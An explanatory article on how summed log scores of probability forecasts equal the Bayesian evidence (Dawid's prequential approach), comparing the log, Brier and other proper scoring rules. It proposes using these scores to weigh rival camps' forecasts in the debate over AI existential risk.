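# Bayesian evidence as a running forecast score, and its use between rival camps on AI risk

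## Rival camps, probability forecasts and the log score

In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the data before anyone saw them. A hypothesis that made the observed data likely gains on a rival that made them unlikely. In 1984 the statistician A. P. Dawid showed that when data arrive in order, this evidence is also the record of a forecaster who states a probability for each new observation, sees the result and is scored on it. He called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Because the record needs only forecasts and outcomes, the forecaster can be a statistical model, a weather office or a group of people with a shared opinion. Such groups matter in the debate over AI risk, where informed people have looked at much the same facts and reached probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

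### What the camps disagree about

Call a group of people who share a broad view of how dangerous AI is a camp, and treat it as one forecaster. The concerned camp gives a high probability to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics give it a very low one. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, the median concerned participant put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. (The journal version is Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

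The two groups disagreed about how soon AI will far outstrip people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would still be for a very capable AI to kill everyone, and how well societies will respond to the danger. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the large mammals that died out on most continents once a more intelligent species arrived. Their median forecasts were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned, when the period was the next thousand years and severe falls in population or well-being counted alongside extinction. Much of their disagreement is therefore about this century and the very worst outcomes.

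Estimates still varied widely in 2026. In *The problem with P(doom)* (short for "probability of doom"), Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of human extinction within a few decades with an expert panel's median estimates of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel was judging a less severe event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the gap would probably be wider if both had answered the same question.

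Waiting for the outcome cannot settle the disagreement between the camps. The deadline in the 2023 study is 2100, long after governments and companies will have made the decisions that depend on the answer. A catastrophe might leave no one alive to learn from it, and survival would do little to show which camp was right, since even the concerned camp gave it a probability of 80%.

The proposal is therefore to compare the camps on many small questions that will soon resolve (receive an agreed answer). Examples are whether a major government will block the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030, and how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2028. Some of these questions are closely related to the main dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe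 by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to check the speed of progress within a few years.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026), who is worried about existential risk from AI, counts "observing whose predictions turn out to be more right" among the ways scientists come to agree. But public debates about AI are full of bold claims and rarely end in precise forecasts that could turn out false, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Their panel of 339 experts, which supplied the 2026 figures above, exists to collect such forecasts every month. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports, for example, that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.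 That statement may be well founded, but it can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability.

The proposal also assumes that a camp with a better record on next year's questions deserves more trust about 2100. That is far from obvious, and the Forecasting Research Institute left the question open in its 2023 study. But the question arises only if the scoring works.

### From one forecast to a Bayes factor

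A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question before anyone knows the answer. For a yes/no question, one number is enough, because the probability of "no" is 1 minus the probability of "yes".

Suppose camp A says 70%, camp B says 40%, and the event happens. Each camp's likelihood is the probability it gave to what happened, so A's likelihood is 0.70 and B's is 0.40. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two:

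Bayes factor = 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75

A reader who follows the contest will already trust one camp more than the other. The prior odds express that trust as a ratio before the question resolves, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a hypothesis after an observation equals its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Write this out for A and for B, divide one by the other, and the overall probability cancels:

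posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

A reader who began at even odds now favors A by 1.75 to 1, or about 64% if one of the two must be right. A reader who began at 4 to 1 against A, or 20%, moves to about 30%. They still disagree, but both have multiplied their odds by the same number. Cotra sees much of the value of science in this, because people will never agree about their priors but can agree "about where the giant likelihood ratios lie". A factor of 1.75 is not giant, so the proposal needs many questions.

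If the event does not happen, the likelihoods are 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B, and B gains by 2 to 1.

By the same arithmetic, reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favor the skeptics by a Bayes factor of only 0.9988 / 0.80, or about 1.25. That is less than B gets from A's single miss above. A catastrophe would favor the concerned by about 167 to 1, but too late for anyone to use the information.

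Both camps may well have the wrong probabilities, in which case the odds between A and B compare two false hypotheses. Even then, the likelihood ratio measures how much better one forecaster did than the other on the outcomes that occurred, as Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a set of lecture slides. The factor of 1.75 can therefore be read this way without assuming that either camp is right, although the 64% above does depend on that assumption.

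### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes/no question, the score is at most zero, and it is zero only when the forecaster gave the actual outcome 100%. Scores are measured in nats, and a lead of 1 nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

| Outcome | A's log score | B's log score | Lead | Bayes factor |
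|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (A said 70%, B said 40%) | −0.36 | −0.92 | A by 0.56 nats | 1.75 to 1 for A |
| Event does not happen | −1.20 | −0.51 | B by 0.69 nats | 2 to 1 for B |

The last two columns hold the same information, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the observation to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 called the log Bayes factor the "weight of evidence". They add that it holds for forecasting rules of any kind, so a camp of people can take the place of a statistical model. Logarithms are convenient for a long contest because they let us add scores instead of multiplying Bayes factors.

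### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule should not let forecasters improve their expected scores by misreporting their beliefs. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes forecasting as a game against Nature in which the forecaster announces probabilities, the outcome is revealed, and the forecaster receives a score that depends on both. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score, judged by their own beliefs, when they announce those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other announcement gives a worse expected score.

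Suppose a tournament paid forecasters the probability they had given to the actual outcome, so that a 70% forecast earned 0.70 if the event happened and 0.30 if it did not. Gneiting and Raftery show that this sensible-looking rule, which they call the linear score, is improper. The table gives the scores that a forecaster who believes 70% should expect from announcing each of four probabilities, and includes the Brier score, a squared-error penalty.

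| Announced probability | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under the linear score the forecaster should claim certainty. Under the log score the best announcement is 70%, and a little calculus shows that this is no accident. If the forecaster believes p and announces q, the expected log score is

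p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p, so the expected score has a single peak at the honest answer. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums this up as "honesty is the best policy". Announcing anything else lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the belief to the announcement. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, which is how Dawid and Musio establish that the log score is strictly proper.

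Honest forecasting also maximizes the expected size of a camp's lead over its rival, because the rival's score does not depend on what the camp announces. A camp that cared only about finishing ahead, by however little, might still have a reason to announce probabilities it does not believe.

A forecaster who gives an event 0% is in effect offering unlimited odds against it. As the bottom row of the table shows, the log score penalizes this forecaster infinitely if the event happens, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The penalty is justified in Bayesian terms because the forecaster's likelihood is zero, so the posterior odds fall to zero whatever finite odds the reader began with, and no later successes can raise them.

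This makes rounding dangerous. If the catastrophe came, the skeptics' forecast of 0.12% would lose them a heavy but finite 6.7 nats, while a forecast rounded to 0% would lose them an unlimited amount. Much of the argument about AI risk concerns very small probabilities. The median expert in the 2026 survey, for example, gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if progress is slow. A camp that writes "0%" when it means "well under 1%" therefore risks ruining its whole score.

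### The Brier score, and which way is up

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, avoids this. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the event in the example happens, A's penalty is (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 and B's is (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36. The worst possible penalty is 1. Like the log score, the Brier score is strictly proper, but it penalizes a single disastrous forecast less severely. Similarly, Dawid and Musio find that when statisticians use the two rules to fit models, the Brier score can limit the influence of a single outlier, while the log score typically cannot.

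The Brier score's drawback for comparing camps is that a gap between two scores does not translate into odds. In the example, the gap is 0.27 and the Bayes factor is 1.75. If one camp instead said 15.7% and the other 1%, and the event happened, the gap would again be 0.27, but the Bayes factor would be nearly 16. Squared error barely separates small probabilities, which is where the camps differ most. Anyone who wants a score that doubles as Bayesian evidence must use the log score and accept its harsh penalties for confident mistakes. For questions with three or more possible answers, the log score is also essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened, regardless of how the forecaster spread the rest.

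According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus score their users with the Brier score and the log score respectively. Writers disagree about the sign of a score. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, so higher is better, and the log scores above follow that convention. Dawid, like most of the recent literature, writes the log score as a loss, −ln of the probability, so lower is better. A's −0.36 in the example is a loss of 0.36 in Dawid's notation, and A leads by 0.56 nats under either convention.

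## Why Bayesian evidence is a sum of forecast scores

We can compare two camps over a long list of questions by adding up each camp's log scores and subtracting one total from the other. If both camps took all earlier outcomes into account in each new forecast, the difference is the log Bayes factor for the whole record, which is what a Bayesian statistician would calculate to compare two models on the same data.

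### The derivation

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the outcomes in the order in which they arrive, and read a vertical bar as "given". The definition of conditional probability says that the probability of two outcomes together is

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁)

Apply the definition again for the third outcome, the fourth and so on, and the result is the chain rule:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

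Every factor on the right is a one-step-ahead forecast, a probability for the next observation given all earlier ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is now the log score of one forecast. The left side is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to everything that happened.

The outcomes don't have to be independent. Suppose one government blocks the release of an AI model, making a second government more likely to do the same. A forecaster who sees the first decision raises the probability of a second block, and the chain rule accounts for the dependence by using that updated probability.

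A Bayesian model contains an unknown quantity, usually written θ, such as the rate at which some event occurs. The model gives a probability for the data under each value of θ, and a prior that spreads belief over those values. Its evidence is the average of the first over the second:

evidence = ∫ p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) prior(θ) dθ

To apply the chain rule, we need to know what such a model forecasts at each step. Write "past" for the outcomes x₁ to xᵢ₋₁. By the definition of conditional probability, the forecast for xᵢ is the evidence from the past and xᵢ together, divided by the evidence from the past alone:

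p(xᵢ | past) = ∫ p(xᵢ | past, θ) p(past | θ) prior(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ p(past | θ) prior(θ) dθ

Bayes' theorem says that p(past | θ) × prior(θ), divided by the integral on the right, is the posterior for θ after the past outcomes. The forecast is therefore

p(xᵢ | past) = ∫ p(xᵢ | past, θ) posterior(θ | past) dθ

The model averages the forecasts from the different values of θ, weighting each by its current posterior probability. After every outcome, weight moves toward the values that made that outcome likely. When we multiply the forecasts, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only the evidence from the full data.

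Statisticians also use this identity to avoid estimating every forecast separately. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, estimate a model's total log score over the later part of a data set. The usual method estimates each forecast by averaging over random draws of θ, then adds up the logarithms. When an observation is very surprising, a few draws dominate the average, and the error can be large enough to change which model scores best. By the identity, the total also equals the log evidence from all the data minus the log evidence from the earlier part. Gustafsson and Villani find that estimating it this way is far more accurate when the data contain outliers.

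### What Dawid added

Dawid (1984) used this elementary mathematics in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, a paper for the 150th anniversary of the Royal Statistical Society. He proposed that statisticians turn any method of inference into a forecasting system and judge it by how well its one-step-ahead forecasts turn out.

Dawid's forecasting systems include weather forecasters, statistical models, and even a rule that always switches to whichever model has done best so far. He treats every system as a black box and judges it only by how well its forecasts perform, regardless of whether the theory behind them is true or beautiful.

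This attitude leads to what he calls the weak prequential principle, that the assessment of a forecasting system "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered for that sequence". The forecasts it would have made if events had gone differently are irrelevant.

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both give a 50% chance of rain on Monday. It rains, and both then give 70% for Tuesday. After a dry Monday, Ann would still have said 70% for Tuesday, but Ben would have said 10%. On Sunday, Ann's overall probability of rain on Tuesday was therefore 70% and Ben's was 40%. A test that compared Tuesday's weather with Sunday's probabilities would score them differently. The weak prequential principle rules out such a test because the forecasts Ann and Ben actually issued were identical, as are their log scores.

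Dawid and Vovk show in *Prequential probability* that significance levels also violate the principle. A significance level is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. It usually depends on the probabilities of many sequences that never happened, so nobody can calculate it from the issued forecasts alone. The log score satisfies the principle because it uses only the issued forecasts and the observed outcomes. This makes a contest between camps much easier to score, since nobody has to work out what the skeptics would have predicted if AI had developed differently.

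Dawid also dropped the assumption that one of the competing models is true. Interviewed by Vovk and Shafer (2023) in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, he said he doesn't believe in the process that statisticians imagine generating their data: "I think there's just data." He traced his approach partly to meteorologists, who had worked out how to grade probability forecasts, and partly to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who urged statisticians to make statements about things they can observe. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked the next day, which may never be possible for an estimate of an unknown average.

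He called the prequential principle "rather vague" and said that hardly anyone had taken it up after the 1984 paper. He also warned that the theory seems to need forecasts that look one step ahead. If a forecaster says every day what will happen a week later, the forecasts overlap, and assessing them depends on assumptions about the underlying process. This limitation matters here because questions about AI often stay open for months or years.

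### Four observations worked through

In the record 1, 1, 0, 1, each 1 means that an event happened and each 0 means that it did not. The sharp model assigns the event a 75% chance every time. In the spread-out model, the event has a fixed but unknown rate θ, with a uniform prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

The spread-out model's opening forecast is 1/2, the average of all possible rates. After the first 1, the posterior density is 2θ, because a rate of 80% makes a 1 twice as likely as a rate of 40%. The next forecast is the average of θ under this posterior, ∫ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3. In general, after s events in n observations, the forecast is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

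| Outcome | Spread-out model's probability for it | Log score | Sharp model's probability for it | Log score | Sharp model's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.69 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −0.41 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3/5 | −0.51 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.75 |
| All four | 1/20 | −3.00 | 0.105 | −2.25 | 0.75 |

The spread-out model's four probabilities multiply to 1/20. The definition of evidence gives the same answer directly. A rate of θ gives this sequence the probability θ³(1 − θ), and the average over all rates is

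∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20

The Bayes factor is 0.105 / 0.05, or about 2.1 to 1 in favor of the sharp model.

Dawid and Vovk offer another interpretation of this number, as a gambler's final wealth. The gambler starts with £1, trusts the sharp model, and bets at the odds implied by the spread-out model's forecasts. Before each outcome, the gambler puts 75% of the money on 1 and 25% on 0. The first forecast was 1/2, so each winning pound returns £2 and the gambler ends the round with £1.50. After the remaining rounds, the gambler has £1.69, £1.69 and £2.11, and the last amount is the Bayes factor. If such a gambler could grow rich without limit by betting against a forecaster, that forecaster deserves no further trust. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) identifies this running likelihood ratio as the canonical measure of evidence for anyone who uses the log score to evaluate forecasts,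 although other valid measures exist outside that setting.

If the same outcomes come in the order 0, 1, 1, 1, the spread-out model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5. Two of the four numbers have changed, but the product is still 1/20. The sharp model still gets 0.105. The spread-out model now leads by 0.69 nats after the first outcome and the sharp model overtakes it later, but the final lead is the same as before.

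The sharp model scores higher here because its rate, 75%, happens to be the one that best fits three events in four observations. It gives the data a probability of 0.105, the highest any single rate can give. The spread-out model includes that rate, but it also includes poor ones, such as 10%, which gives the data a probability of only 0.0009. The average over all the rates is 0.05, so the spread-out model scores 0.75 nats lower because it doesn't fix the rate in advance. A camp can claim the sharp model's score only if it named 75% before the first outcome, since anyone can pick the best rate afterward.

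This price looks different in a longer record:

| Record | Spread-out model's total | Sharp model's total | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 events in 4 | −3.00 | −2.25 | Sharp by 0.75 nats |
| 30 events in 40 | −24.27 | −22.49 | Sharp by 1.78 nats |
| 2 events in 4 | −3.40 | −3.35 | Sharp by 0.05 nats |
| 20 events in 40 | −29.36 | −33.48 | Spread-out by 4.12 nats |

When the sharp model has the right rate, ten times as much data adds only about 1 nat to its lead, because by then the spread-out model has learned the rate and forecasts almost as well. When the event happens only half the time, the sharp model is still slightly ahead after four observations, but after forty it trails by about 61 to 1 because its forecast doesn't change with the data.

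*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2015) shows that when both models are right, each extra unknown quantity lowers a model's score by about half the logarithm of the number of observations. A model with no value of θ that fits falls behind in proportion to the number of observations. Over a long contest, a camp that starts with an open mind and learns from events therefore loses little compared with a camp whose model cannot fit.

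An extremely vague prior can make the correct model lose. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) took 100 data points scattered around a line with a slope of 0.5, and compared the correct model, which had an unknown slope, with a model that had no slope. The correct model won by 2.6 nats when the prior for its slope had a standard deviation of 1, but lost by 2.0 nats on the same data when they widened it to 100. The wider prior put almost all its weight on lines that were far too steep, which made the early forecasts very poor. Since the prior affects the scores of these early forecasts most, many statisticians leave them out of the total, as Gustafsson and Villani describe.

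### Why the total has to use the log score

The four observations also show a problem with the Brier score when we compare the spread-out model with a forecaster who says 46% every time.

| Order of outcomes | Spread-out model's Brier total (lower is better) | Stubborn forecaster's Brier total | Spread-out model's log total (higher is better) | Stubborn forecaster's log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
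| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1.084 | 1.086 | −3.00 | −2.95 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.104 | 1.086 | −3.00 | −2.95 |

Under the Brier score, the spread-out model wins in one order and loses in the other, although the data are the same three events and one non-event and neither forecaster believes the order matters. Under the log score, the stubborn forecaster wins by the same small margin in both orders.

Fong and Holmes prove that this follows from a requirement on how models are scored. When the order of the data carries no information, a model's total score must be the same whether the observations arrive one by one, in any order, or all at once. They call a score that meets this requirement coherent.

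Their proof starts with a loss, a number that measures how badly a value of θ fits an observation. Losses add up over observations, and each update multiplies the weight on each θ by exp(−w × loss), where w is a positive constant. The score for a new observation is the logarithm of the posterior average of g(loss), for some continuous, decreasing function g. The problem is to find which g makes the total score coherent.

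Suppose first that the prior puts all its weight on one value of θ, so that there is nothing to learn. Scoring two observations with losses a and b separately must then give the same result as scoring them together, which means that

g(a) × g(b) = g(a + b)

Only exponential functions do this, so g(loss) = exp(−λ × loss) for some constant λ. If the prior is divided between two values of θ, the first observation shifts their weights, and the two ways of scoring agree only if λ equals w or λ is zero. A λ of zero would give every observation the same score. That leaves λ = w, so scoring and learning must use the same function. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the loss is minus the log likelihood and w is 1, so g(loss) is the likelihood itself and the total is the log evidence.

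The theorem covers only scores that are the logarithm of an averaged function of the loss. It doesn't cover a plain sum of Brier penalties, but the shuffled record shows that such a sum isn't coherent.

Coherence means the total is the same in every order, so we can average over all orders without changing it. Fong and Holmes use this to show that the evidence equals a thorough form of cross-validation, the common practice of fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. The evidence is the sum of the average test scores for held-out sets of every size, from one observation to the whole data set. For the four observations above, the sum covers all 15 possible held-out sets.

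*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) derives the log score from a different requirement, that a forecaster should get the same total for answering one detailed question as for answering a coarse question and then a finer one. Suppose a camp gives 50% to no AI incident next year, 30% to a minor incident and 20% to a major one, and a major incident happens. The log score is ln 0.20 = −1.61. If the organizers had first asked whether there would be any incident (50%) and then how serious it would be (40% for major), the total would have been ln 0.50 + ln 0.40, which is also −1.61. The Brier penalty, summed over the possible answers, is 0.98 for the single question and 1.22 for the pair. An organizer who used the Brier penalty could therefore change the gap between two camps by splitting questions.

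Exponentiating the gap between two Brier totals, as we do with log scores, doesn't give a unique set of odds. In the original contest between the sharp and spread-out models, the Brier totals are 0.75 and 1.084, and the gap of 0.33 would become odds of 1.4 to 1. But some people calculate the Brier score by adding the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every penalty and would make the odds 1.9 to 1. Nothing in the forecasts determines which version is right. The log score gives odds of 2.1 to 1 without requiring this choice.

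Many statisticians now update with a loss of their own choosing in place of the likelihood, and call the result a generalized posterior. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that this is ordinary Bayesian updating only if the loss is minus the log likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. With any other loss, the quantity used as the evidence is arbitrary, because adding a term that depends only on the data to the loss changes this quantity but not the posterior. Two models that learn in the same way could then have different "evidence", so a Bayes factor between them has no fixed meaning. Summed Brier scores can therefore be used to rank the camps, but not to work out how far to shift the odds between them.

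### The case for other scoring rules

Dawid's prequential approach works with any loss, not only the log score, and he and Musio argue that other proper scoring rules are sometimes better for choosing between models.

Their main complaint is about priors that do not add up to 1. A statistician who wants to assume nothing about an unknown average may treat every real number as equally plausible. No ordinary probability distribution does this, so the statistician has to give every value the same density c, and nothing determines c. The evidence is then proportional to c, so doubling c doubles the Bayes factor in favor of the model, whatever the data are.

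Dawid and Musio escape by scoring the slope of the log forecast instead of its height. Multiplying a density by c adds ln c to its logarithm, and adding a constant to a curve does not change its slope. The simplest rule of this kind is the Hyvärinen score. For a bell-curve forecast with mean μ and variance σ², and an outcome x, the score is

((x − μ)² − 2σ²) / σ⁴

and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so honesty still pays, and it can save a great deal of computation because the constant that makes a density add up to 1 is often the hardest part to calculate. A statistician can also choose a proper rule that matches the losses in a real decision. The usual price is some loss of statistical efficiency.

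They also show that under many proper rules, including the log score, a sum of one-step-ahead scores will typically pick out the true model in the long run. The Brier score is another of these rules, so if one camp has the right probabilities and the other's stay clearly different, summed Brier scores should eventually put the right camp ahead.

But Dawid and Musio's own results show that they give up agreement between scoring all the data at once and scoring one observation at a time. Suppose one model says an average is zero, another leaves it unknown, and the true average is zero. If we apply the Hyvärinen score to all the data at once, the needlessly complicated model wins about 16% of the time, however much data we collect, but if we apply it one observation at a time, the chance of this error falls toward zero as the data grow. The difference between the complicated model's two totals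 also grows without limit. Dawid and Musio consider having two versions an advantage, because a statistician can choose the one that works better. In a contest between rival camps it would be a nuisance, since each side could argue for the version that favors it.

The problem that motivates their proposal hardly arises for camps. A camp that says 30% has given a complete forecast, with no undetermined constant, and a forecast on a yes/no question has no slope to score. A stronger argument for replacing the log score is that it harshly penalizes a single confident mistake.

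Choosing what to score can matter as much as choosing the scoring rule. Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues (1999), in *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks*, compared ways of choosing a classifier, a model that predicts one variable, such as a diagnosis, from several others. On 18 real data sets, ordinary evidence performed poorly because it also counts how well a model predicts the other variables. The best method was a prequential score that counted only the forecasts of the variable of interest. Its total depended on the order of the data, even with logarithms, because the model also learned from variables that the score left out. Similarly, the camps learn from all the news about AI, while a tournament scores them on a short list of questions.

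Statisticians are still developing alternatives to the log score. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) describes a way to update beliefs about forecasting simulators with any loss, summed over one-step-ahead forecasts. The user has to choose a number, γ, that sets how much weight the record gets relative to the prior. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is minus the log likelihood and γ is 1. The choice of γ affects how far a forecasting record shifts the odds between two camps, which is the question in dispute, and only the log score comes with γ already fixed.

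## What a camp must supply for its score to count as evidence

A statistical model gives a probability for the next outcome whatever has happened so far, which is why its log scores add up to its evidence. A camp consists of people who disagree with one another, change their minds, and often answer a questionnaire only once. Anyone can still add up a camp's log scores, but the total counts as evidence only if the camp, like a model, has given a probability for each outcome based on the ones before it.

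### The scoring procedure

For two camps, Dawid's approach comes down to these steps:

1. The organizers publish a list of questions, each with a resolution date and a rule for deciding the answer.
2. Each camp submits one probability for the next question on the list, without seeing the other camp's number.
3. The question resolves.
4. Each camp adds its log score to its running total.
5. Both camps revise their views on the remaining questions as much as they like.
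6. The camps and organizers repeat steps 2 to 5 until the list runs out. The difference between the totals is the log Bayes factor.

The dates in step 1 need care. Suppose ten questions ask whether various AI milestones will happen by the end of 2030. Camp A gives each 60%, camp B gives each 30%, and neither changes its forecasts. By 2027 four of the milestones have happened. If the organizers score those four and leave the other six open, A leads by 16 to 1. But these questions can only resolve early as "yes". If the other six milestones don't happen by the deadline, B finishes ahead by 1.8 to 1.

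Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, find the same problem in tests of AI forecasters on past events. One example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who hears in 2025 that the question has resolved can deduce the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the scoring date. An organizer can do this by asking about short periods, such as whether a milestone will happen in 2027 if it has not happened before then.

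Dawid also has a rule of "no peeping", meaning that the forecast must come before the outcome. The organizers should follow it too, by writing their questions before the outcomes are known. Questions written afterward from news reports tend to be about things that happened, since newspapers rarely report that nothing did. Paleka and colleagues found that, on one set of yes/no questions written this way, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right by exploiting such shortcuts.

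Both camps will read the news between questions, and the procedure allows this. Dawid and Vovk show that their main results still hold when forecasters use outside information, such as temperature readings in a forecast of rain. The total then measures how well each camp forecast the listed questions given the news. A camp gets no credit for predicting the news itself.

### Forecasts that take earlier results into account

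Suppose a camp thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. AI systems take four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, one after another. The camp gives them a 90% chance of passing each one if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A rival camp gives them a 60% chance of passing each one and thinks the results are independent. The systems pass all four.

The camp's first forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. A pass is nine times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, so after the first result the camp gives fast progress a 90% chance. Its second forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

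| Benchmark | Camp's chance of fast progress beforehand | Camp's forecast | Camp's log score | Rival's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| All four | | 0.328 (product) | −1.11 | −2.04 |

The camp's joint forecast, which assigns a probability to every combination of results, gives four passes the same 0.328: 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328. The rival gave four passes a probability of 0.6⁴, or 0.130, so the results favor the camp by 2.5 to 1.

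Now suppose the organizers ask for all four forecasts at the start and never ask again. The camp answers 50% for each, because it thinks each benchmark, taken on its own, has a 50% chance. Multiplying the four answers gives 0.0625, and the camp loses to the same rival by 2.1 to 1. The camp's beliefs have not changed, but the organizers have scored it as if it thought the results were independent, which it does not believe.

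A camp that regarded every benchmark as a coin toss would also answer 50% four times. Separate forecasts can't distinguish this camp from one that is unsure about the pace of progress but will soon find out. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about AI systems that classify images, reporting that a small added component barely changed a network's separate predictions but greatly improved its joint ones.

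More data doesn't help a test that relies on separate forecasts. Before any data arrive, the spread-out model from the four-observation example gives every future observation a 50% chance of being an event. But under that model, the share of events will settle at the unknown rate. Dawid and Vovk show that a test requiring the share to settle at 50% would almost certainly reject the model even if it was correct.

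*Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) calls the total from updated forecasts the posterior score and the total from repeating the opening forecast the prior score. Only the posterior score equals the log evidence. In the example, the camp's posterior score is −1.11 and its prior score is −2.77.

The prior score can be higher than the score from updated forecasts. If the results had been pass, fail, pass, fail, the updated forecasts would have given them a probability of 0.0081, compared with 0.0625 for four answers of 50%. Under its own model, the camp should expect to gain about 0.83 nats from updating, because it gives a 66% chance to four passes or four failures. But if the benchmarks were coin tosses, the camp would keep drawing conclusions from noise.

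Jacob and colleagues show that the prior score can stay higher than the posterior score forever when a model is wrong. In their example, a model assumes that observations are scattered around an unknown average with a variance of 1. Its opening forecast has a variance of 2, because it allows for not knowing the average. If the true average is zero and the true variance is 2, that forecast is perfect. Learning the average then narrows the forecast to a variance of 1, which eventually lowers the score by about 0.15 nats per observation. A prior score that stays higher is a sign that a camp is learning the wrong lessons, but the posterior score is still the measure of its evidence.

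Updating also takes away much of the reward for gambling. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. Many questions in such a contest depend on a few hidden causes. In their example, most of a set of questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who treats one election result as certain will either score very badly or beat everyone who gave their real probabilities.

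In the benchmark example, such a gambler would assume fast progress and forecast a 90% chance of a pass each time, giving four passes a probability of 0.656. The gambler beats a camp stuck at 50% by 10.5 to 1, but beats the camp that updates by only 2 to 1. The 2-to-1 margin is fair, because the gambler made one lucky guess about a question that the updating camp thought was 50/50. If AI systems had failed all four benchmarks, the gambler would have lost to the updating camp by about 3,300 to 1.

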